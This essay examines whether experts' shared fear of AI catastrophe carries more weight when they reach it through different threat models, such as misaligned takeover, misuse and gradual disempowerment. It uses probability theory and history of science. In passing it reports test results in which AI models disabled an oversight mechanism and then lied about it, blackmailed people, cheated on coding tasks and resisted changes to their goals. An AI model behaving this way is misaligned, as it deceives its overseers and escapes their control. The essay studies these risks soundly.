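# Does agreement on AI risk count for more when people reach it through different threat models?

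## Threat models, conclusions and three things agreement could show

Many researchers who study advanced AI think it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control. Each has a threat model, an account of the steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe. They disagree about what would go wrong, how long it would take, and whether the AI would do what its makers intended.

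Ana and Ben are two such researchers. Ana expects catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. She thinks engineers will not learn in time how to give a very capable system the goals they want, and that the system will seize power because power helps with almost any goal. Ben expects catastrophe from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do great harm. He thinks engineers will learn to build obedient systems, and that some person, company or government will use one to dominate everybody else.

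Ana and Ben are invented, but real people defend both positions. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) trace arguments like Ana's to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, among others, and arguments like Ben's to Friederich and Yum. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take both dangers seriously and describe them as a dilemma, because Ben's catastrophe requires a system that obeys its operators, while Ana's requires one that does not.

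Suppose a listener with no settled view hears Ana and Ben both say that catastrophe is coming. Their disagreement about how it will happen might reassure her, or their agreement might worry her more than if they had the same threat model. Before she can decide, she needs to know what the two threat models are, how strong a conclusion Ana and Ben share, and what kind of inference she is drawing from their agreement.

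### The main threat models

Most of these accounts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can act on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

In a rapid takeover, a single system whose goals conflict with human interests quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. Its builders gave it the wrong goals by accident, and whatever those goals are, it can pursue them better with more resources and without people interfering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this reasoning the instrumental convergence thesis. They report a serious objection from Sharadin, who argues that seizing extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than acquiring a moderate amount.

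Gradual loss of control does not require a sudden leap or a hostile machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, as competition pushes them to hand more decisions to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of outcome passive loss of control, and keeps "active" for cases in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight.

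In the misuse threat model, people deliberately use AI to cause a disaster. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* gives one reason to expect this: terrorist groups lack skilled labour because very few talented people want to help them, and AI could supply it. A small group might release an engineered disease, while a larger and richer one might use AGI to set up a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

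States' fear of each other's AI could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a government which believes its rival will soon gain total military dominance has a reason to attack first. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Better intelligence might reveal where the other side keeps its submarines and missiles, and faster military decisions would leave less time for the two sides to talk.

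Competition could also erode human values without any war or takeover. When companies or countries can gain an edge by giving up privacy, equality or leisure, those that do so tend to displace those that don't. AI may make this competition fiercer and extend it to more of life. People might still formally head every institution but live in a world that almost none of them would have chosen, because only what competes well has survived.

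Other lists divide the risks differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count five routes, but they include an accumulation of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse and do not list the erosion of values separately. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers about five scenarios, two of them from one essay, "What failure looks like". Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In a forum post, *evolution of my ai safety threat models*, one writer went from four threat models in June 2025 to three in March 2026, after moving war under misuse and economic disruption under gradual disempowerment. Because the total can fall without any change in the world, the number of threat models is a poor measure of how much support the conclusion has.

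The categories also overlap. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that someone can misuse AI by tampering with a system's training, which can produce a misaligned system. Many people also hold more than one threat model. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, describes public alarm about both criminals spreading a deadly disease and AI systems going rogue. Much of the real disagreement is about how much weight each threat model deserves.

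### Possible, non-negligible, likely

Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe may mean that it is possible, that it has a non-negligible chance, or that it is likely. It is possible if some coherent sequence of steps leads to it and nothing we know rules it out. This claim is so weak that someone who puts the chance at one in a million can accept it. A non-negligible chance is one large enough to affect what a sensible government does. How large that is depends on the stakes, so a 1% chance of extinction qualifies even though a 1% chance of rain does not. "Likely" means more probable than not.

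Well-known estimates fall in different places on this scale. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. That chance is non-negligible and alarming, but Hubinger can accept it without thinking extinction is likely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at effectively zero. Hubinger and Yampolskiy agree that the chance is non-negligible, but they may agree on nothing stronger, since a group agrees only on what its least confident member accepts.

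Cautious reviewers often draw weaker conclusions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk is large or that there is none. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, judges a takeover by malign AI agents "plausible but not guaranteed", and thinks the arguments about bad human actors raise the chance of disaster "but not massively". Two people who each defend one of these arguments may agree on the word "catastrophe" but differ considerably in how likely they think it is.

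They may also have different events in mind. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a catastrophe kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population and reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity can never recover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a much lower threshold. It asked experts in 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median answer was 62%. Experts therefore come close to agreeing that serious harm is likely, but this is very little evidence about extinction. Franzen shares Ben's mechanism but not his conclusion. He fears people using AI to oppress and kill other people, but says he is not so worried about AI killing everyone.

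### Routes, arguments and testimony

Even when Ana and Ben share a conclusion, hearing that "they agree, though for different reasons" can lead a listener to three separate inferences. The example of a burglary helps distinguish them. A burglary is more probable if a house has both an unlocked back door and a broken window latch than if it has only one of these faults. If the owner comes home to muddy footprints and an empty jewellery box, each is a sign that a burglary has happened. And if two neighbours ring her at work to say that someone has broken in, she has reason to believe it before seeing anything herself.

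The unlocked door and the broken latch correspond to routes to catastrophe. More routes may make catastrophe more probable, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw this inference from their list of five. The inference is about how the world could go. One person who thinks that both misalignment and misuse are live dangers can draw it alone, and it would be just as good if Ana and Ben had never existed.

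The footprints and the empty box are like separate arguments for one hypothesis. Scientists reason this way when different methods give the same result. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) discusses the standard example, the physicist Jean Perrin's case for molecules. Several unlike methods of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, gave matching values, which would be very unlikely if there were no molecules. In the AI case, the single hypothesis is less obvious. The argument that power is useful for almost any goal supports the hypothesis of a misaligned takeover, while the argument that AI would supply terrorists with skilled labour supports the hypothesis of a misuse catastrophe. Both raise the probability of "some AI catastrophe", but each does so only by raising the probability of a different kind.

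Evidence within a single threat model can resemble Perrin's situation more closely. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which AI models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. That result and the theoretical argument about the usefulness of power both bear on the claim that a misaligned system would resist human control.

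The neighbours on the telephone correspond to testimony. If Ana and Ben know the subject, their belief in a coming catastrophe is some evidence for it, even for a listener who cannot follow their reasoning. AI Impacts lists expert opinion separately, under "general evidence", because a survey answer about extinction doesn't point to a particular scenario. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complaining in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about human extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out.

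A listener can easily count the same evidence twice by giving full weight to both Ana's argument and Ana's belief. If she has already weighed the argument, Ana's belief adds only what the argument left out, such as years of experience with real systems or a judgement that Ana cannot put into words. If she has not read the argument, Ana's belief has to stand in for it.

Disagreement over mechanism doesn't matter when agreement is taken to show that there are several routes to disaster, because an open route stays open even if some people deny it. It matters much more when agreement is treated as testimony, because each person thinks the other is wrong about how the disaster will happen.

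### A worked example

We can use probability theory to calculate how much two reports should change the listener's belief in a hypothesis. Her prior is the probability she gives the hypothesis before hearing them. If her prior is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, meaning a 10% chance that the hypothesis is true against a 90% chance that it is false.

A report's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a researcher like Ana would predict catastrophe with 60% probability if catastrophe is coming and 30% probability if it is not. Her report's likelihood ratio is then 60/30, or 2. If a researcher would predict catastrophe 90% of the time whether or not it is coming, her report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

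As Stegenga and Menon set out, the listener gets her new odds by multiplying the old ones by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Ana's report raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. If Ben's report also has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the two reports are conditionally independent, she can multiply the odds by 2 again. That gives odds of 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

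Counting cases gives the same answer. We can imagine 1,000 possible futures that look alike today, 100 of which contain a catastrophe, and keep only those in which the researchers say what they actually said.

| What the listener has heard | Futures with catastrophe | Futures without | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Ana's report | 60 | 270 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
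| Ana's and Ben's reports | 36 | 81 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The last row assumes conditional independence. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Ben gives his warning in 60% of the 60 catastrophic futures in which Ana gives hers, and in 30% of the 270 safe futures in which she does. These rates would be the same if Ana had given no warning.

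The word "conditionally" is needed because the reports are not independent for someone who does not yet know the truth. Before hearing anything, the listener should expect a 33% chance of a warning from Ben. After hearing Ana's warning, she should expect a chance of about 35%, because the warning has made catastrophe a little more probable and Ben responds to the same fact. This link does not reduce the value of Ben's report as evidence, but a link that would remain even if she knew the truth does. For example, if Ben merely repeats whatever Ana says, his report removes no futures from the table, and the probability of catastrophe stays at 18%.

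Two such reports leave the listener well short of "likely". She would need four, all conditionally independent, to get past one half (16 to 9, or 64%). Her starting point matters just as much. AI Impacts records the objection that human extinction is rare and so deserves a very low prior. Someone who starts at one in a thousand and hears the same two reports ends at about 0.4%, so she can accept both reports as evidence and still be almost sure that Ana and Ben are wrong.

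The sum also requires both reports to be evidence about the same hypothesis, here that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Ana and Ben each made a more specific claim. If the hypothesis is instead that a misaligned system will cause an existential catastrophe, Ana's report still raises its probability, but Ben's may well lower it, because he expects AI systems to follow instructions.

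## The view that several separate routes make the conclusion robust

Ana's and Ben's reports together raised the listener's probability from 10% to 31%. They would have raised it just as much if Ana and Ben had shared one threat model, provided that their reports were conditionally independent. Some people think the difference between the threat models should count in its own right. They call a conclusion robust when different methods or assumptions lead to it, and they trust it more than one that depends on a single method or set of assumptions. Their best examples come from physics.

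### Consilience and the argument from coincidence

William Whewell wrote in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840) that a good hypothesis must explain the facts that prompted it and should predict new facts of the same kind. Ancient astronomers did both with epicycles, a system of circles upon circles that predicted eclipses correctly but misdescribed the heavens. Whewell gave much more weight to a hypothesis that also explains facts of a different kind, which nobody had in mind when framing it. He called this the consilience of inductions, because the different classes of facts have "jumped together".

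Whewell's main example was Newton's theory of gravitation. Astronomers inferred universal gravitation from small disturbances in the motions of the moon and planets, then found that it also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow swing in the direction of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence," Whewell wrote of such cases, and he knew of no hypothesis with this kind of support that had later proved false.

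Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's, so consilience does not guarantee exact truth. But Newton's law remains a very good approximation, so the example still largely supports Whewell. Coko's *Hypothesis and Consilience* contrasts Whewell with his contemporary John Stuart Mill, who denied that explaining different classes of facts is an argument for a hypothesis's truth.

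Some of Whewell's cases involve agreement on a number. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and his answer was very close to an earlier calculation from the colours of thin plates. Jean Perrin argued for the existence of molecules in the same way, but with many more methods. He calculated Avogadro's number from the way tiny grains of resin settle and jostle in water, and his result roughly agreed with figures from quite different phenomena, including the blue of the sky and radioactive decay.

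The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Stegenga and Menon quote, said that this agreement would be "miraculous" if matter did not consist of molecules and atoms. The argument from coincidence is that each procedure would still give some number if there were no molecules, but nothing would make the numbers match.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong evidence from agreement can be. Suppose that, in a world without molecules, each method would be equally likely to give an answer in any of ten orders of magnitude. Each additional method would then have a one in ten chance of matching the first, so the chance that four would all match it is one in 10,000. If molecules exist and the methods are sound, a match is almost certain. The likelihood ratio of the agreement is therefore close to 10,000, compared with 2 for Ana's report.

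The methods have to differ, because otherwise a single fault could produce all the matching answers. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a biologist who sees the same structure through several kinds of microscope has good reason to think it is really there, since the instruments rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". When the methods share a fault, the agreement is only pseudo-robust, a term that Stegenga and Menon trace to the philosopher William Wimsatt.

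Wimsatt also saw a practical advantage in supporting a conclusion with several separate arguments, because the conclusion may still stand if one of them fails. When a conclusion depends on one long chain of reasoning, a single bad step leaves it unsupported. A scientist who found an error in Perrin's work on resin grains would still have had to explain the other measurements.

### What the view amounts to for AI

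A defender of this view first needs a single hypothesis for the threat models to support. One candidate is that people will permanently lose control of their future if they build systems far more capable than themselves without taking much more care than they do now. Ana supports this hypothesis with facts about how engineers train AI systems, Ben with what people have done with power over others, and someone who fears gradual disempowerment with how firms and states behave under competition. These are different bodies of evidence, as the orbits of the planets and the precession of the equinoxes were for Newton's theory of gravity. A reliable method of giving AI systems the right goals would defeat Ana's argument but not Ben's.

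The defender can also use another of Whewell's tests. He thought that when scientists extend a true theory to new facts, the assumptions they add follow from the old ones or require only slight changes to them. With a false theory, they have to add a largely unrelated assumption for each new fact, as astronomers added another epicycle for each irregularity in the planets' motion. The threat models arguably pass this test, because in each of them whoever or whatever controls the most capable systems can override everyone else, and nobody can reliably prevent it.

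An idea that general may be too easy to satisfy. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI will have very large effects and that large effects tend to bring large risks. It also gives the objection that electricity has very large effects too, yet nobody treats power companies as a threat to human existence. The defender needs a hypothesis broad enough to cover several threat models and specific enough to exclude electricity.

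### Disjunctive arguments about AI

Writers on AI more often express the view by calling the risk disjunctive. A disjunctive argument holds that an outcome can come about in any of several ways, while a conjunctive one needs every step to hold. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes many ways AI could lead to disaster, which differ in how an AI could become dangerously capable, how it could gain autonomy and when it might turn against humanity. Most of this variety lies within one threat model. It helps Ana answer the objection that her story depends on a particular sequence of events, but it doesn't help Ben.

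The computer engineer Wei Dai has made a wider disjunctive case. *The main sources of AI risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019) originally listed 26 sources and had grown to 35 by August 2021. Some are technical, such as an AI that learns the wrong goals. Others would remain a problem even if AI systems did as their users wished. For example, an AI could advance dangerous technology faster than people gain the wisdom to use it, or a small group could use AI to impose its values on everyone. Dai warned that the list is not fully disjunctive, because some entries are causes or special cases of others.

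Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, gave the argument its best-known form in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He reasoned that if survival requires several things to go right, then ruin requires only one of them to go wrong. He described survival as a small target that humanity has to hit, correcting some readers who had supposed he saw catastrophe that way. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

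Soares sorts the requirements into three groups, which concern the state of the world, research, and the organisation that builds AGI first. A leading organisation must have a workable plan for using AGI to make the world safe, and enough time to carry it out. Alignment researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The managers of the organisation that builds AGI first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Soares admits that the requirements are not wholly separate, because a good enough technical solution might make up for poor management.

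These are all ways one threat model could come true. Soares's 90% covers only misalignment and leaves out misuse. His post therefore supports Ana's conclusion but gives no separate support to Ben's.

The ten arguments that AI Impacts collected cover a wider range. One is that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI would dominate humans in the same way. Another concerns AI systems that pursue goals incompatible with human welfare. Others concern speed, competition, and people who agree on policy today but would choose terrible futures for one another if they had much more power. The last is based on expert opinion, with median estimates of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment often between 0.4% and 5%.

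AI Impacts notes that the arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms. There are therefore fewer than ten routes, but not necessarily less support, since Newton also had several kinds of evidence for one hypothesis. A shared premise weakens the case more. The comparison with animals and the argument about incompatible goals both assume that greater ability brings power. AI Impacts answers the comparison by observing that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them, and the argument about goals by pointing out that there are many forms of power. Both replies challenge the shared premise, so anyone persuaded by them should lower her confidence in both arguments.

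### Ngo's question to Dai

Richard Ngo's 2020 post *AGIs as collectives* considered what would follow if AGI consisted of many cooperating agents. In the comments, Ngo said that reducing an AGI's agency, its tendency to pursue goals of its own, should make it safer, since the main arguments for danger depend on agency. Dai disagreed. He thought the arguments for AI risk were "highly disjunctive" and that most types of AGI were probably unsafe, including those with little agency.

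Ngo replied that most arguments about the future are bad, and that nobody had examined most of Dai's closely enough to give them even moderate credence. He suspected a halo effect, in which a few well-developed arguments make the others seem stronger than they would in isolation. He asked how hard Dai had tried to imagine each argument on the assumption that the others were false. He also asked whether the arguments would persuade anyone if Eliezer Yudkowsky were wrong about intelligence explosions, in which an AI's abilities increase extremely quickly, and Paul Christiano were wrong about AI systems that seek influence.

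Dai answered that he thought he had done this. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky is wrong there is no intelligence explosion, and if Christiano is wrong somebody builds an AGI that tries to do what its operators want. Dai had written many of his arguments with that world in mind. Ngo accepted the answer and retracted his "pointed questions".

Ngo conceded only that Dai's arguments did not take their premises from Yudkowsky and Christiano. He still thought the burden of proof falls on anyone who proposes a way for the world to end. Dai replied with the analogy of someone before the nuclear age who finds only one danger well argued, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and who therefore feels safe once engineers rule out such bombs. This person would have missed the danger of deliberate nuclear war, which needed no exotic physics.

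The analogy supports the robust view, because the general worry about nuclear weapons was sound even though the atmosphere did not burn. It is less help in deciding which of Dai's own arguments to believe, since an argument can be independent of the others and still be weak. Ngo read three of Dai's posts at his invitation. In one, Dai argued that AGI would greatly increase economies of scale. Ngo doubted that this effect would matter much compared with differences in intelligence between AGIs, and called the danger possible but "very far from a coherent picture". He could not tell what Dai meant in another post by solving "metaphilosophy", the study of how philosophical reasoning works. The third was about how AI might corrupt human values. Ngo found much of it sensible but thought a plausible case for existential risk would need a lot more work.

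### The removal test

Ngo's question can serve as a general test of whether two threat models support a conclusion separately. The listener supposes that one threat model is wrong and says which premise failed. She then gives up that premise wherever else it appears and asks how probable the other threat model now looks. If it looks about as probable as before, the two are separate supports. If it looks much less probable, some of its apparent strength came from a premise they share.

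The result depends on why the first threat model fails. The table removes misaligned takeover, Ana's threat model, in four different ways.

| Why there is no misaligned takeover | What happens to the misuse threat model |
|---|---|
| Engineers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend | It survives and may grow stronger, because would-be dictators get obedient systems |
| AI never becomes much more capable than people | A dictatorship built on AGI becomes unlikely, but terrorists may still use weaker AI to help make a disease |
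| Greater ability does not bring much power | The would-be dictator loses most of his advantage, while the danger from an engineered disease remains |
| Companies and governments become far more careful | It weakens, because careful institutions also guard against misuse |

Ben's threat model holds up best if Ana is wrong about engineering, where they disagree most openly, and much worse if she is wrong about something they both assume, such as the power that very capable systems would bring. So the listener can't run the test just by asking Ben whether he needs Ana's argument, because he can truthfully say no and still share half her premises.

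She should also run it the other way, supposing that there is no catastrophic misuse. If that is because governments keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists and would-be dictators, Ana's threat model is almost unaffected, since it doesn't require a malicious person. If it is because AI cannot help anyone develop a sufficiently destructive technology, a misaligned system loses one possible weapon but may have other ways to gain power.

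Soares's treatment of misuse is a removal test of this kind. He asks what danger would be left if humanity had solved alignment and met his other requirements, and judges it "much more moderate and tractable", because a world that had managed all this would have reasonable people in the right places. Dai considers much the same world and still finds it dangerous. They disagree about what we could infer from a solution to alignment. In the world Soares imagines, people have also met his requirements for caution and good management, so he removes the shared premise of human carelessness along with misalignment. If engineers found alignment easier than expected, their success would be little evidence of anyone's good sense, and Ben's threat model would keep most of its force.

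A route is harder to remove in practice than in a thought experiment. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one bad outcome can make another more likely. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies would keep them from terrorists but concentrate power. Distributing them widely would spread power but make them available to terrorists. This gives the robust view some support, since blocking Ben's terrorist route may make his dictator route more likely.

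### A single factor that could defeat every route

A single outside factor might block all the routes, however many there are. Soares anticipates part of this objection, acknowledging that the things that must go right are correlated, since a civilisation that can solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the rest. He says the single variable that could defeat his whole argument is whether humanity will rapidly become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

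He thinks this is unlikely and cites the COVID pandemic, when the US government at first banned private testing. Ngo, in his exchange with Dai, said the pandemic had made him a little more optimistic, because several countries had handled it well and democracies had been willing to shut down their economies for longer than he had thought possible. Since two informed people can draw opposite lessons from the pandemic, it is poor evidence for either forecast.

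Another possible defeater is a premise that Soares did not list. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. If that is false, everything on his list could go wrong and people might still survive. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and AlphaGo Zero needed only about 72 hours of playing against itself to overtake some 2,500 years of human thought about Go. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that the premise is itself disjunctive, because any of several advantages, such as speed, could be enough for an AI to outperform humans at science and engineering. These arguments are good support for the claim that AI could become a better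 scientist than any human, but that may not be enough for it to defeat all of humanity.

A reader of Soares's post made the most general version of the objection, arguing that a list of many ways to fail doesn't justify extreme confidence unless there is also reason to think that nothing outside the list could change the conclusion. The reader was very sure that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, but because of the laws of physics, not a list of things that might go wrong with one. No comparable law guarantees an AI catastrophe. Progress in deep learning could stall for decades, computer chips could stop improving, governments could cripple AI research, or alignment could turn out to be easy.

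The best reply is to ask how probable these factors are. Another reader put the chance of a decades-long stall below 5%, and the chances of sufficiently strong regulation and of easy alignment below 10% each. This reader thought an end to cheaper computing would mostly delay matters by a few years. On these guesses, the chance that something blocks misaligned takeover is at most 25%. Easy alignment would not block misuse, because Ben's dictator needs obedient systems, so for a listener who also takes misuse seriously, the chance that something blocks every route is at most 15%.

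The objector disputed only probabilities above 90%, and agreed that someone could justify a figure above 50% without a strong disjunctive argument. A 15% chance that every route is blocked would cap the risk at 85%, but it would lower a 10% risk only to 8.5%.

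## The view that disagreement about mechanism reveals a shared mood

The robust view depends on the assumption that Ana and Ben believe in catastrophe because of their arguments. Suppose somebody convinces Ana that engineers can give AI systems the goals they intend. She gives up her threat model, but after a month of reading she is just as worried, now about misuse. A listener might wonder whether her first argument ever had much to do with her belief.

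Some critics think cases like this are common. They attribute the agreement to a shared mood, a disposition to expect disaster that would lead people to the same conclusion whatever the argument or evidence. They see the disagreement about mechanism as a clue to this mood, because people who start with a conclusion can each find a different reason for it.

If they are right, reports like Ana's and Ben's have likelihood ratios close to 1, and a listener who heard both would stay near 10%. This would not make the arguments themselves any weaker. A gloomy person can find a sound argument, and someone who can follow it doesn't need to know why she went looking for it. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had urged people to doubt the assumptions behind work on AI risk, and to doubt even more the extreme-sounding attitudes that follow from them. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*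 (2017) considers whether the core idea is right separately from how people discuss it.

### Two worldviews

The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel (2025), in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. In one view, AI is a normal technology, like electricity, that society can adapt to with research and regulation. The other view comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an AI smarter than all of humanity together would kill us. Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel "above 95 percent".

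Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument, but with AI risk she could hardly hold both in mind. She concluded that each camp has a worldview whose assumptions, ways of reading evidence, methods of prediction and values all support one another. An outsider can easily miss one faulty part, so she recommends breaking the whole story into its parts.

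This diagnosis applies equally to optimists. If one worldview leads Soares to treat a chatbot's failure as a warning, another leads his opponents to treat it as a bug that somebody will fix. The diagnosis also can't explain Ana and Ben without an extra step, because Samuel contrasts people with opposite conclusions. Ana and Ben share a conclusion but disagree about whether engineers can make AI obedient, which is one of the largest assumptions in the debate.

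Oldenburg and Papyshev find competing visions of the future among three groups: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists who want to unleash AI, and scholars who stress the harm AI does now. But they studied manifesto-style texts, which people write to announce their values. Arguments would look unimportant in such texts even if they were the main thing that had persuaded people.

### An argument from 1879

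In one chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator thinks of a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones, then imagines machines that repair themselves, reproduce and finally replace the human race. His friend Trost answers that machines depend on people: "When we cease, they cease." In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gross (2025) remarked on how well the chapter anticipated modern fears.

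A critic in the comments argued that if people could foresee the case for doom in the 19th century, the details of modern machine learning can't be what persuades them now. They might instead be persuaded by a feeling that artificial life is bad by default and biological life good. The critic applied this argument only to the claim that doom is likely, and accepted that a Victorian could have shown it to be possible. Someone who would have put the chance of doom at 95% in 1879 doesn't owe most of her confidence to deep learning, the method behind current AI. She would if she had said 5% on abstract grounds and moved to 95% after seeing deep learning.

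One reply brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics. His belief doesn't show that the Wright brothers' technical reasons were irrelevant, because a rough expectation can be sound and later evidence can refine it. Another reply applied the critic's argument to optimists. Some Victorians surely thought that machines could never be dangerous, because God would protect us or because tools always serve their owners. By the critic's reasoning, a modern optimist's technical arguments would be a cover for the same faith.

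A third reply separated two probabilities that people often run together:

chance of catastrophe by a given date = chance that AGI arrives by then × chance that it then causes catastrophe

Suppose someone has long put the second factor at 50% but the first, the chance that AGI arrives in time, at only 10%, for a total of 5%. If progress in deep learning raises the first factor to 80%, her total rises to 40%. Technical evidence has made her estimate eight times as high, though her reason for thinking AGI dangerous is as old and abstract as Eliot's. The critic objected that anyone who always expected AGI to come eventually should not grow more pessimistic merely because it is coming sooner. That is correct for the chance that catastrophe ever happens, but her estimate is of the chance that it happens by 2040, which does rise if AGI is likely to come sooner.

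A shared mood could go unnoticed in the second factor. One participant said that no technical fact about current systems had moved them more than the simple thought that building minds vastly smarter than ours seems dangerous. This is roughly what the critic predicted. But that thought is an argument, even if a simple one, and the listener can examine it.

### A theory that fits every observation

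Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, and they say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they criticize the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and mostly leave aside its supporters' feelings. The book argues that current training methods give AI systems alien preferences, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted.

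Yudkowsky and Soares support this with cases where AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or drew users into delusion. They say that friendly systems sound friendly because their makers trained them to, so their manner reveals little about their motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. They also think the bad behaviour looks human, not alien. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee that AI with today's language abilities would be easy to make friendly, then insisting that the theory had allowed for it all along.

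Bad behaviour can be evidence for a theory only if good behaviour is evidence against it, but the two needn't be equally strong. Suppose the theory of alien preferences gives a system a 5% chance of misbehaving seriously in a certain test, and the rival theory gives it 1%. Misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of alien preferences, while good behaviour has a ratio of 95/99, or about 0.96, which is very weak evidence against them. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat the two kinds of evidence differently, provided that they lower their confidence slightly after each good result. Fifty good results, if they were conditionally independent, would cut the odds on their theory to about an eighth. Fifty conversations with the same chatbot are far from independent, but good behaviour in them should still lower the odds somewhat.

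Defenders also answer that the theory has passed a test. People in the field expected as early as the 2000s that an AI would resist changes to its goals, and in 2024 an experiment showed Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus doing so. How much this supports the theory depends on what those people wrote down beforehand and how specific their predictions were.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are entirely right, they have shown only that one version of Ana's threat model is untestable. Ben's doesn't depend on alien preferences. Someone can also hold an untestable theory calmly and for bad reasons, so showing that a theory is untestable doesn't show that a mood produced it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) criticizes the same book more mildly, since people may yet settle an unsettled question.

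### A century of failed apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor looks for the mood in whole societies. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), he observes that people living through the Industrial Revolution did not expect technology to end civilisation. The idea became popular only after the First World War, when politicians and novelists feared that the next war would destroy civilisation.

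After 1945 the fear centred on nuclear weapons, but the expected mechanism kept changing. At first people expected the blasts to end civilisation. Then they feared fallout that would make the whole planet radioactive, and in the 1980s nuclear winter, in which soot blocks the sunlight and harvests fail. Alarm about industry shifted similarly, from overpopulation to exhausted resources and pollution, and later to global warming. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich popularised the prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s and was later a chief organiser of the nuclear-winter campaign.

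Landau-Taylor thinks people keep proposing new mechanisms for catastrophe because many of them feel that industrial civilisation ought to destroy itself. They give a predicted apocalypse 20 or 30 years to happen, then lose interest, though no one has refuted the prediction. Of AI he writes that, beneath the models and graphs, experts "just kind of feel a vibe that it's happening soon". He also says that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time.

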